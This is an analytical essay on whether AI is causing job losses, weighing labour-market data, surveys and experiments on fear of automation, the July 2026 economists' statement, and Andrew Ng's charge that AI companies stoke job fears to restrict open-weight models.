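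This measure would also miss a lot. The recent one-year fall in customer service jobs was painful for that occupation but came to less than 0.1% of American employment. The mix of occupations also does not change if a software company hires ten experienced developers instead of ten graduates, since all of them are developers.

The Yale researchers compared AI with the arrival of personal computers in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, and Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) reports that the pattern looked similar. Computers barely changed the mix of occupations in their first three years, but over the following decades they eliminated a lot of typing and filing work. A slow start therefore fits both Hinton's forecast and Ng's.

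A more recent Yale update found that AI's early effect was slightly sharper than that of computers or the internet, though modest, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. The update again found no link between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment.

Peter McCrory, head of economics at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 after reviewing 18 months of the company's research. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, quotes him as saying that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", at least not yet. McCrory compared people in jobs where Claude automates a large share of the tasks with people in less exposed jobs, and found that unemployment had not risen in the exposed group relative to the others. He attributes this to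 AI's uneven abilities. Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the government's database, and people still have to direct the systems and catch their mistakes.

His finding contradicts his chief executive's warnings, which makes it more credible. But an AI company benefits when people believe its products aren't destroying jobs.

A rough calculation shows how large an effect McCrory could have detected. Official unemployment figures by occupation come from a monthly household survey that includes roughly 50,000 people in the labour force. If a quarter of them are in the exposed group and 3% of that group are unemployed, his result depends on fewer than 400 unemployed people in any one month. Unemployment in the exposed group would have to rise about 0.6 percentage points more than in an equally large comparison group to be distinguishable from chance. That is about 250,000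 people nationally. Combining a year of surveys might lower the threshold to around 100,000.

McCrory's result is therefore good evidence that AI has not put several hundred thousand extra people in exposed jobs out of work, but weak evidence about smaller effects. AI could have caused all the cuts that employers blame on it without the effect showing up, because the cuts are spread over many months and some of the people laid off will already have found new jobs. In LHH's study, 36.9% of those laid off because of AI had work again within three months, compared with 46.2% of other clients.

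McCrory's comparison also leaves out graduates who have never had a job, because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. If AI mainly harms people by keeping them from getting a first job, many of those people will be in neither of his groups.

Data on demand for workers are more worrying. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) found that demand for the roles most exposed to AI had fallen since October 2022 relative to the least exposed. It also found that companies that adopted AI had increased their headcount faster than those that hadn't. Ng could fairly cite the second finding as support, although growing companies may be more willing to buy new tools.

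Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that publishes the monthly count, said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer goods makers and insurers have joined technology companies in citing AI, and are tying it to long-term plans for how work gets done. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November for all reasons, the most in any month on record and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Over-hiring in the pandemic technology boom explains cuts at an insurance company much less convincingly than it explained Block's.

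## Students and workers: what fear of AI does to their choices

Far more people fear losing a job to AI than have lost one. Li and Ng's complaint about fear therefore has some merit, because even a small harm from fear adds up when it affects tens of millions of people. Someone who believes that AI will soon outdo them may stop learning, avoid a promising field or refuse to use the new tools, and end up worse off.

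That can be right only if fear changes what people do and the change is a mistake. A student who gives up a subject because of a frightening forecast loses out if the forecast is wrong, but gains if the jobs do disappear.

### Li on motivation, and Ng's two students

Li called motivation "the most important and underappreciated word in education", according to Buntz. She said teachers fear unmotivated students more than slow or badly prepared ones. She blamed the way people talk to students about AI, which she summed up as "AI can do this. Just use it." She also said when companies advertise AI by the exams it can pass, teachers think first of cheating, and some then reject it altogether.

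That kind of sales talk may well put students off learning by promising them an easier life, not by frightening them. It would do the same damage even if nobody had ever forecast job losses, so Li's argument about motivation is mostly an argument against overselling AI.

Ng cited two students who had contacted him. One, in high school, had grown depressed while using ChatGPT and wondered why she should bother trying to write as well as it did. The other asked which major would still be relevant in three years. According to WAV Group, Ng worried more broadly that exaggerated predictions could discourage people from learning AI and convince workers that their future is already settled.

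The girl who wrote to Ng fits the proposed mechanism best, although she was discouraged by the quality of ChatGPT's writing, not by a forecast about jobs. The student who asked about majors was worried about work but still planned to study. Two messages can't show how common either reaction is, and people who have given up completely are unlikely to write to Ng, so he may hear from the more motivated ones.

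### How frightened people are

Gallup surveyed 23,717 employed American adults in February 2026. Kemp, in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, reports that 18% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI or automation would eliminate their job within five years. Among people whose employer had adopted AI, the figure was 23%. The overall figure had been 15% in the previous two readings and 14% in 2023, according to Buntz. With so many respondents, a three-point rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

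Most of these people are only moderately worried, though. Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that in most of Gallup's surveys since 2023, just 3% to 4% of workers have called losing their job "very likely".

Workers give more alarming answers when asked for a percentage. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues surveyed 25,146 Americans between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (2026). On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. If that were accurate, about 32 million Americans would lose their jobs to AI by early 2028. The job cuts that employers have blamed on AI this year come to less than 1% of that number.

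The 20% probably reflects worry more than a considered forecast. In a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13% on average. A 20% chance over two years is about 11% a year, which would leave only about 2 percentage points for all the ordinary reasons people lose jobs. More than half of the workers who don't use AI on the job put the risk below 5%, so a minority with very high guesses must be pulling the 20% average up.

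Workers can also be too calm about automation. *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) asked 3,012 German workers in 2022 what share of their occupation's core tasks a machine could do, and compared their answers with expert ratings from the research institute of the German employment agency. About two-thirds of the workers guessed too low, and only a fifth guessed too high. In the occupations that were easiest to automate, the typical guess was 30% and the typical rating was 75%.

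The German workers estimated which tasks machines could do, while the Americans estimated job losses, so the two groups could be wrong in opposite directions. Someone may underestimate what machines can do and still expect too many layoffs. The German ratings date from 2019, before chatbots could write a competent letter, so ratings for office work would probably be higher now.

General unease about AI is more common than fear for one's own job. In August, two weeks after Ai4, Li told Bloomberg that technologists, herself included, need to explain AI's benefits more clearly. IT之家's *李飞飞：身为科技从业者，应把AI能带来什么好处讲得更清楚* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which half of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI's spread in daily life. It says that people in many Asian countries are more positive, which Li puts down to schools that take AI seriously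 from an early age. American concern goes well beyond jobs, and the report also describes growing local opposition to data centres over their use of water and energy.

### Fear and the working day

Gallup surveys many of the same people repeatedly, so Makridis could compare each worker's answers over time. When workers thought they were likely to lose their job to technology, they were less engaged and less satisfied at work, and they reported more burnout. Each difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average worker from the 50th to about the 58th percentile for burnout.

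Comparing people with themselves rules out anxious personalities as the explanation, but not events that cause both fear and misery. For example, a company that announces a reorganisation around AI may make its staff's jobs worse and give them good reason to worry in the same month.

The frightened workers were also 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another job. Gallup rightly presents this to employers as a cost, but looking early is a sensible precaution for a worker whose job really is in danger. This is close to what Hinton meant when he said people are right to worry.

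### Telling workers that their job is at risk

Experiments are a better way to find out whether fear changes behaviour. Researchers give a random group of workers some information about automation, give the others none, and then ask everyone about their plans. Because the choice is random, any difference between the two groups' plans must come from the information or from luck.

After the German workers in their sample had guessed, Lergetporer and colleagues told a random group what share of the core tasks in their own occupation machines could already do. This information raised an index of worries about work by about 0.1 standard deviations. It also made people say they were more likely to train within the next two years, either in longer courses for their present job or for a new occupation.

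| What workers said they would do | Without the information | Effect on all workers | Effect in highly automatable occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of further training | 40.7% | +2.3 points | +4.6 points |
| Chance of retraining for a new occupation | 27.1% | +3.4 points | +5.2 points |
| Share of pay they would give up while training | 9.6% | +1.3 points | +2.6 points |

The people with the most reason to worry reacted most, by planning to prepare. Workers in occupations that are hard to automate barely changed their plans, and the same was true of workers over 60, who have little time left to benefit from a course.

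Among workers in the German data who got no information, those who thought machines could do more of their occupation's tasks were more interested in further training, but only up to about half of the tasks. Beyond that point, interest in further training fell, while interest in retraining for a different occupation kept rising. This is only a correlation. The fall may have less to do with the loss of motivation Li described than with the fact that few people want to get better at a job they expect to vanish, since these workers were still interested in learning a different one.

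Heß and Miano (2026), in *Worker Beliefs about Occupational Mobility*, found a similar reaction in a survey of 4,506 full-time German workers that began in November 2024. They told some people in highly automatable occupations how much of their work machines could do, and how much machines could do in two similar occupations with higher typical pay. This raised the stated chance of looking for a job in those two occupations by 4.8 percentage points, from about 14%. Nine months later the effect was 8.1 points.

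The later figure is uncertain because only 218 people got this version of the information, and if they answered the follow-up at the same rate as everyone else, about 80 of them did. The data are consistent with anything from roughly 3 to 13 points. Other workers got the same warning along with facts about whether they would need retraining or a licence, and after nine months they were less than one point above the workers who had been told nothing. Heß and Miano have linked the answers to official employment records, so they can eventually check who actually moved.

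American workers reacted differently. In early 2022, Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 people in the US labour force how likely they were to lose their job to automation within ten years (*The Impact of Fear of Automation*, 2023). The average answer was about 35%. The researchers then told a random half what other workers in the same occupation had guessed in an earlier survey. Those guesses were lower than some people's own answers and higher than others'.

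Bad news had no detectable effect on plans to retrain or change occupation. It made people more likely to say they would join a union and more supportive of higher taxes and a basic income. It also made them less likely to say they would vote, which is the result in these experiments that comes closest to giving up.

Golin and Rauh's results also show why ordinary surveys can mislead. When the researchers changed people's beliefs, plans to retrain did not change. Yet in the group that got no information, frightened workers were much more likely to plan to retrain, so anyone who looked only at that group would conclude that fear makes Americans prepare.

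The two countries may differ because the Germans got expert ratings of tasks, while the Americans got other people's guesses, although the researchers told half of the Americans who saw these guesses that they came from a study by Oxford economists. Money may matter too, since the German employment agency can pay up to the full cost of a long course, depending on the size of the company. A worker who can't afford to retrain may sensibly put more hope in a union.

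### What the experiments leave out

If fear were stopping people from training, reassuring them should make them train more. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg tested reassurance by giving people in the United States and Germany research findings about automation and jobs. According to Lergetporer and colleagues, people who learned that automation had not reduced total employment worried less but did not change what they planned to do at work. This is evidence against Ng's view that gloomy stories hold workers back, at least for gloom mild enough that a few sentences in a survey can remove it.

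Nearly all of these results concern plans, which take no effort to state, but Lergetporer and colleagues also measured one small action. At the end of the survey, they offered everyone more information about courses and funding, and 38.6% accepted. Workers who had just heard about the risk to their occupation were no more likely to accept than the others.

Money and employer support may matter more than fear in workers' decisions about training. Among the German workers, 45% said they couldn't afford further training, and the same share lacked support from their employer. Many workers also underestimate what they would earn if they changed occupation, which may keep them in a declining job even if they aren't afraid. Heß and Miano's respondents expected to earn slightly less, on average, if they moved to one of the similar occupations, but people who had made such moves earned about 6% more.

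The experiments also didn't test the belief that worries Li and Ng. The researchers told people that machines could do much of one occupation, but the student who despairs of writing may believe that AI will be better than her at whatever she learns. Hinton's statement that AI will be able to do any job a call-centre worker could retrain for implies the same. People who accept it might well stop trying, because neither training nor changing occupation would look worthwhile.

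Heß and Miano have a little evidence that fear of automation wasn't putting German workers off other occupations. People who thought machines could do much of the work in another occupation were just as willing as others to look for a job there. But most of them expected AI to raise their own earnings or leave them unchanged, so very few can have held the bleakest view.

### Managers who hear the same news

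Fear could also lead to job losses by changing what employers do. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,995 American and British managers to watch one of three videos, each about two minutes long. The first summarised evidence that AI displaces workers, the second summarised evidence that it raises productivity, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

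The video about displacement reduced managers' intentions to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. It also lowered their staffing intentions, which cover both hiring and layoffs, by 0.2 standard deviations. About 58% of managers who saw it had lower staffing intentions than the average manager who saw the neutral video, compared with the 50% expected if it had no effect. The drop was largest among managers who had been planning to hire.

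Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to showing that fear itself threatens jobs. If a manager puts off hiring because of a video, someone misses out on a job even though nothing has been automated. Merritt and colleagues think the managers wanted to keep things as they were, which would explain why they became more cautious about both AI and hiring.

This result does not show how many jobs would be lost. The managers answered minutes after the video, and nobody knows how many of them later changed a hiring decision. The video's effect on their reluctance to adopt AI was also about twice as large on the researchers' scale, and that reluctance could protect some of their existing staff. It is therefore unclear whether such a video would ultimately raise or lower employment.

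### Changing majors

Nearly half of American college students have considered changing their major because of AI's effect on the job market, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors*. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that only 16% have switched because of AI (21% of men and 12% of women). Among students in technology subjects, 70% have thought about changing and 25% have done so.

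Axios groups students by what they study now, so someone who had left computing for nursing would no longer count as a technology student. The 25% must therefore be mostly people who moved into technology because of AI, or from one technology subject to another. Vocational subjects have a similar share, 26%, which may include people who moved there to get away from office work. The poll is good evidence that AI is affecting students' choices, but it can't reliably show whether they are moving into technology or out of it.

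Enrolment figures for computer science would show whether fewer students are choosing it, but not how much of any fall was due to fear of AI. Young developers have had trouble finding jobs since the pandemic boom ended, and a student who reads about unemployed graduates may choose another subject without any opinion on what AI will do in ten years. Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads Are Responding to the Rise of AI* ranks degrees by their exposure to AI, using the jobs that young graduates with each degree held before generative AI arrived. This is a sensible way to check whether students are avoiding exposed subjects, but computing also has a weak job market for beginners, and the ranking can't separate that reason for avoiding it from exposure to AI.

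A better comparison would use subjects that are highly exposed to AI but whose graduates still find work easily. If students were leaving those too, fear of the future would be the more likely reason.

In *College students wary of the job market are changing course*, Gecker and Sanders describe Josephine Timperman, who arrived at Miami University in Ohio planning to study business analytics and learn skills that would stand out to employers. Two years later, AI could easily do the basic statistics and coding she was learning. Her worry began with what AI could already do, which more cheerful talk from the industry would not have changed.

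Whether changing major is a mistake depends on the job market several years ahead. Suppose a computing graduate will earn $90,000 a year if demand for beginners recovers and $40,000 if AI takes most of their work, while a graduate in another subject will earn $60,000 either way. On earnings alone, computing is the better choice unless the chance that AI takes most of the work is above 60%. Frightening stories do harm if they raise a student's estimate of that chance from 40% to 80% when 40% was right. If 80% is right, a student who switches because of the stories earns $10,000 a year more on average. A student who starts in 2026 will usually graduate in 2030, and Hinton and Ng would give very different estimates for that year.

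Several research teams are running or planning experiments on students, but none has published results yet. *Adapting to AI*, a trial that researchers at Michigan State University and elsewhere registered in 2026, will give some undergraduates information about how AI has changed various occupations, give others unrelated information, and follow both groups' choices in student records. Its planned end date is 2036. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice* will test optimistic and other accounts of AI on young Danes who are finishing or have recently finished high school. Huang, Mao and Shi (2026) have registered a similar experiment in China, *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices*. The Michigan trial should be the most useful for judging Ng's claim, because it can show which courses students take.

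### Do frightened people avoid AI?

Refusing to use AI out of fear could put a worker's job at risk. In Gallup's survey, technology workers who rarely used AI were more likely to have been laid off. People Matters reports that the gap remained after Gallup allowed for age, education and industry. The gap may still be partly due to the kinds of job in which people use AI.

But frightened people don't seem to use AI less. Makridis found that workers who used it at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to expect to lose their job as those who used it a few times a month or year. Hartley and colleagues also found that, among people in similar occupations, those who used AI ten more hours a week put their chance of losing their job to it 3.2 points higher.

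The most likely reason is that people learn what AI can do by using it. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, more worried users were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics and designing technology, which are often the core of a job, while less worried users were more likely to use it for writing. A programmer who watches AI write a whole program may wonder what is left to do, whereas someone who asks it to tidy up a report still feels that the work is their own. The survey can't rule out that fear also increases use, since worried people may practise with AI to protect themselves.

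People who avoid AI mostly give reasons other than fear. In Gallup's survey, fear of losing a job was a less important reason for not using AI at work (Fortune, 2026). One worker, Pisone, saw no need for help with PowerPoint slides, having taken the time to learn to make them well. Such pride in a skill could leave Pisone behind just as fear could. A December 2025 survey of nearly 2,000 Americans found that people's use of AI at work depended on whether they expected it to make them more productive and, even more, on whether they expected it to teach them something useful for their career (WashU, *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market*).

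Students also worry about AI but use it anyway. Buntz cites figures from the research organisation RAND: the share of students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December, and 67% agreed that using it more harms critical thinking. If students are learning less because of AI, it is more likely because they let it do their homework than because they are too afraid to use it.

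Good management seems to reduce the fear. Makridis found that the link between frequent AI use and fear was much weaker among people who felt that their employer respected them or cared about their wellbeing. Workers may be judging how their employer will use AI as well as what it can do. Someone who trusts their manager may expect, perhaps correctly, to keep their job even when AI does half of their work.

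### Is fear a bigger threat than automation?

None of these studies compares the harm of fear with the harm of automation, so the claim that fear is the bigger threat to jobs is untested. A fair comparison would need to measure both harms in the same unit, such as lost earnings. It would compare what people lose over ten years when automation replaces their work or removes their chance of a first job with what people lose when a mistaken fear of AI leads them to a worse career, plus the jobs that nervous managers never fill. Researchers have begun to measure the effects of automation, but their evidence on fear is little more than people's stated plans.

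Fear of AI could affect people's spending as well as their careers. Hartley and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people cut their spending when they expect a layoff. If enough people did so because of AI, shops and restaurants would sell less and employ fewer staff. Fear would then be destroying jobs, but nobody has measured whether this is happening.

The harms of fear would also be hard to separate from those of automation. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, workers in the more exposed occupations put their risk at 21% on average, compared with 16% for the rest. Their fear therefore depends partly on what AI can do. A programmer who sleeps badly after watching AI do a week's work in an afternoon is suffering from fear that automation caused.

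## The economists' call to prepare, and the charge of fearmongering

Fear of AI can influence governments as well as students and workers. At Ai4, Li worried about frightened policymakers, and Ng accused AI companies of frightening them on purpose. Three weeks earlier, a large group of economists had published their own warning, which is a useful comparison because most of the people behind it don't sell AI.

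### "We Must Act Now"

The economists published their statement, "We Must Act Now", on 13 July 2026. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release, *We Must Act Now* (2026), lists four organisers: Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the payroll study of young workers; Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto; Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia; and Tom Cunningham of METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do.

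The statement is 88 words long, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see*. It says that AI may become "radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It mentions large-scale job displacement as a risk and big gains in living standards as an opportunity. It calls for economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it towards complementing people. It doesn't propose a law, a budget or a deadline.

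More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later the number was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The Decoder lists Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke among the laureates. Other signatories include Tyler Cowen and Niall Ferguson, who are on the political right, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic.

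Acemoglu's signature is the most surprising, because he has long been sceptical of big claims about AI and productivity. In Lichtenberg's *We are driving in the fog* (2026), he says recent advances have made him more worried about near-term disruption. He told China Daily (*Tech experts, economists warn of rapid AI disruption*, 2026) that AI would do great harm to people's livelihoods if it did what robots did to manufacturing, only faster.

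The signatures don't show that economists share Hinton's forecast. The statement says only that AI "may" become much more powerful and "could" displace many workers, so someone who puts the chance at one in ten could sign it. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists from a month earlier. Eight expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected a net loss and three a net gain.

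### When is a warning fearmongering?

A warning is fearmongering if the speaker exaggerates a danger, or how certain it is, in order to get something. The statement exaggerates neither. Cunningham said in the press release that "we are driving in the fog", a comparison Hinton has also used for prediction. Brynjolfsson used stronger language in China Daily, saying he worried that the world won't be ready for "the tsunami that's coming". But a month later the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which he directs, announced his updated payroll results under a headline that began "No Widespread Displacement", rather than leading with the more alarming 19% gap for young workers.

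Korinek has a possible conflict of interest. He is on leave from his university to run a research programme at Anthropic on the economics of transformative AI (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*). But nothing in the statement would obviously help Anthropic sell its models or hurt its competitors.

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, had a different objection, that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine, and said that the people who steered nuclear power destroyed it. Ng also used nuclear power in his May letter as an example of fear leading to bad policy.

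One reply is Korinek's comment in the press release that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI may give them only a few years, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". His argument depends on AI changing the economy unusually fast, and American employment figures don't show this yet. If the change takes thirty years, governments can wait for better evidence, as Cochrane would prefer.

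The amount of evidence a government needs also depends on what it is preparing to do. Suppose it could spend $1 billion on a system for paying benefits quickly after mass layoffs, and the system would save displaced workers $20 billion if the layoffs came. The system would be worth building if the layoffs were more than 5% likely. A law that kept useful AI off the market would be much harder to justify, because it would cost a great deal if the fear proved mistaken. Cochrane's objection is strong against that kind of law but weak against better benefits or data.

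Better data would be useful whoever is right. Lichtenberg describes an analysis by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who compared five measures of how exposed occupations are to AI. The measures differed most for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, who are some of the people most often told that AI threatens their jobs. Measures based on what AI could do in theory showed higher exposure than those based on how people use it, partly because the theoretical measures don't account for whether employers find AI worth the cost.

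### Ng's charge and Amodei's forecast

Ng told the Ai4 audience that leading AI companies were often behind the fearmongering. Buntz quotes him as saying their aim was to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models". Ng said companies that had warned of human extinction, or of AI taking over a large share of jobs, were now lobbying to keep AI closed.

The companies do have a motive, because anyone can run an open-weight model for the cost of the computing power, which limits what a company can charge for a closed one. But Ng is right about jobs only if the companies exaggerated the likely job losses, sought laws against open-weight models, and used the predicted losses to argue for those laws.

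In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that within five years half of entry-level white-collar jobs would be gone and unemployment would be between 10% and 20%. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he urged companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. Jensen Huang of Nvidia replied that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it", which is close to Ng's charge. Huang agreed that some jobs would become obsolete but expected AI to create many others.

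*Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, questions the scale of the predicted job losses. It says entry-level white-collar jobs make up less than 15% of the US labour force, or at most about 25.5 million jobs. Losing half of them over five years would mean losing about 2.6 million a year. American employers already lay off or dismiss nearly that many people in a typical six weeks. Most of those people find other work, but that would be harder if similar jobs were disappearing everywhere.

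By the same numbers, the two parts of Amodei's forecast don't fit together well. If AI eliminated 12.8 million entry-level jobs and none of those workers found another, unemployment would rise from today's 4% to about 11.5%. Even 10% would require four out of five of them to stay unemployed. Unemployment of 20%, the top of his range, would take about 27 million more unemployed people, so most of the losses would have to come from jobs other than the entry-level ones people usually quote. Amodei did expect some losses among more senior staff.

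Other people have made Amodei's forecast sound worse. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* says he predicted the loss of half of white-collar jobs and unemployment of 20%, omitting "entry-level" and the lower unemployment figure. At Ai4, Ng attacked a scenario in which half of all jobs are lost. At least some of the exaggeration therefore comes from people who disagree with the forecast.

The forecast looks too high so far, and Anthropic's head of economics has found no significant effect on the American labour market. But the forecast runs until May 2030. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei had started to change his account by May 2026, two months before the public fight over open-weight models, when a frightening forecast would have been most useful for lobbying. He may have had other reasons to sound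 less alarming, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### What the companies asked for

In July 2026 several AI leaders published proposals for the US government. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes most of them. The proposals don't show that the industry is united against open-weight models.

| Who | What they wanted | Likely effect on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
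| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | An industry-funded body, overseen by the government, to test the most advanced models before release | Could delay or stop a release if the tests became compulsory |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Meta and others | No premature restrictions on open models | Protects them |
| Amodei, Anthropic | Compulsory safety tests, limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation | No ban, but a disadvantage for the strongest ones |
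| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Wide access to very powerful AI | Protects them |
| More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies | International tools for slowing AI development if necessary | Depends on how governments used the tools |

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), the companies' joint letter of 24 July, argues that open-weight models strengthen competition and help people defend against cyberattacks. It admits that nobody can recall a model once it is released, but says prohibition is the wrong response. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, including Amazon; SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company; and AMD, which later agreed to buy Li's company.

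OpenAI and Google had therefore publicly opposed the kind of law Ng described more than a week before he described it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory that declined to sign the letter. The public record doesn't support a charge against the leading companies as a group, although signing took little effort and companies can take a different position in private meetings.

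Anthropic is a harder case. Three days after the letter, it published a reply by Amodei, who wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about his main worries, which were authoritarian governments with superior AI, and cyberattacks and biological attacks.

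But Amodei's proposals would hinder Anthropic's open-weight competitors. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and Amodei says it helps Chinese companies, many of which release open-weight models, stay within a few months of the best American models. Compulsory tests would apply to both open and closed models, but open models might fail more often because users can remove their safeguards and developers can't withdraw the models after release. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but says restricting access may favour large AI companies. Ng could reasonably say that such rules might keep the strongest open-weight models off the market even without an explicit ban.

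None of this shows that Anthropic is insincere. It asked for compulsory testing even though government export controls took its best models offline for nearly three weeks this summer. Some of the AI companies' other requests don't fit Ng's explanation either. In June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI asked Congress to require checks on sales of synthetic materials that could be used to make biological weapons (Fortune, 2026). *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in September the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported slowing the development of the most advanced AI. A slowdown that didn't apply to everyone would give open-weight developers time to catch up.

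The weakest part of Ng's charge is the connection with jobs. Amodei doesn't mention employment in his reply on open-weight models. Job losses would be a strange argument for banning these models, since a call centre can replace its staff with a closed model just as well. A ban might slow displacement a little by making AI more expensive, but Amodei doesn't argue for it on those grounds.

Ng's suspicion of the companies is reasonable, but a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a forecast false. Ng has an interest too, because his students benefit from free models, and that doesn't make his claims false either. The companies that signed the letter also have interests. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open-weight model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers to run it on. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides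 has kept the debate shallow.

### The steering wheel, and rules by sector

Hinton also distrusts the companies, but while Ng thinks they want regulation that hurts their competitors, Hinton thinks they want to avoid regulation, as the tobacco industry did. He said the AI industry had spent a lot of money persuading people that AI development is the accelerator and regulation the brake, but he thinks "Regulation is like the steering wheel." He made the same point at a conference in Geneva, where he said opponents of regulation want "a very fast car with no steering wheel", according to Black Belt News Network.

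WAV Group reports that Hinton wants companies, at a minimum, to test powerful AI systems before release and give the results to the government. Amodei asked for something similar, though Hinton has no AI company to protect. Hinton also wants AI companies to pay the writers and artists whose work they train on, which Anthropic and its competitors have more reason to dislike.

The steering-wheel comparison is a good answer to people who say that all regulation slows progress, but it leaves open what the rules should aim for. Testing a model for dangerous abilities won't reveal how many call-centre workers it will replace. Acemoglu's view is more relevant to jobs. He says the race to build AI that matches people at everything amounts to a plan for "displacing humans from meaningful work", and wants developers to build tools that complement workers. Governments could encourage this through research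 funding, or by taxing wages less and software more. But the same tool can both complement workers and replace them. The assistant that helped new support agents also let a company handle the same number of customers with fewer people.

Li thinks governments should regulate AI where it touches health care, finance, transport and other sectors that already have rules. This helps with jobs because regulators who know a sector can decide which tasks still need a qualified person. American rules, for example, already require a doctor to read every scan. But most call centres and marketing departments have no such regulator, so Li's approach would do little for many of the workers Hinton is most worried about.

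She also rejected the choice between open and closed models as artificial. She pointed out that nuclear physicists publish most of their research while governments tightly control uranium. The comparison doesn't settle what to do about open-weight models, because people can use a published model immediately, unlike a physics paper. Advanced chips are probably AI's closest equivalent to uranium, so Li's example fits Amodei's chip controls better than it fits a ban on open-weight models.

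Ng doesn't trust governments or large companies with this much control, and he worries that a few companies will decide who gets to use AI. Open-weight models protect against that. Whether they also protect workers depends on who gets the money that AI saves.

### Productivity and the labour share

"Increased productivity does not automatically produce shared prosperity," Li said, according to Kenneth Washington's report. Economists often measure how widely a country shares its income by the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. If an average worker produces $100,000 a year and earns $50,000, the labour share is 50%. If AI then raises production to $130,000 and pay to $55,000, the worker earns 10% more, but the labour share falls to 42%. The amount that goes to owners, lenders and the state grows by half, from $50,000 to $75,000.

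So pay can still rise when labour's share of income falls, but people who live mainly on wages gain less from growth than people who own companies, and those who lose their jobs may gain nothing. Li's "soft landing" is meant for those who lose their jobs, but retraining programmes have had mixed results, so the education she wants may not be enough.

In a later talk at the same conference, Korinek gave a reason to expect a lower labour share. Companies can buy more machines but can't manufacture workers, and this scarcity helps keep wages up. It would ease if AI could do the work. The Current reports him as saying that "if labor suddenly becomes reproducible," growth will speed up even more, but labour's share of the economy will probably fall. For example, if AI can do an hour of legal research for $5, no firm will pay a person $40 for work of the same quality.

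People could still earn good money from work that AI can't do, and that work might pay more in a richer economy. Korinek expects the remaining jobs to centre on governance, oversight and dealing with other people. Pay depends more on how many such jobs there will be, and how many people can do them, than on how fast the economy grows.

Open-weight models don't remove this problem. In their July letter, the companies say competition from these models will keep AI's gains "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Competition should lower the price of AI and reduce its developers' profits. But if AI can do an hour of legal research for $1 instead of $5, a person who does the same research is even worse off. The savings go to law firms and perhaps their clients.

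The American labour share has been falling gradually for decades. Employees' pay and benefits made up well over 55% of gross domestic income around 1970 and make up roughly half now. Gross domestic income is the total that people, companies and the government earn from production in the country.

A decline that began so long before today's AI is weak evidence for Korinek's prediction. The share can also fall for reasons other than machines replacing workers. Gross domestic income includes import duties, so higher tariffs reduce the percentage that goes to pay. It also includes an allowance for equipment wearing out, which grows when companies buy many computers that they will soon have to replace. And it counts self-employed people's earnings separately from employees' pay, so the share can fall when more people work for themselves.

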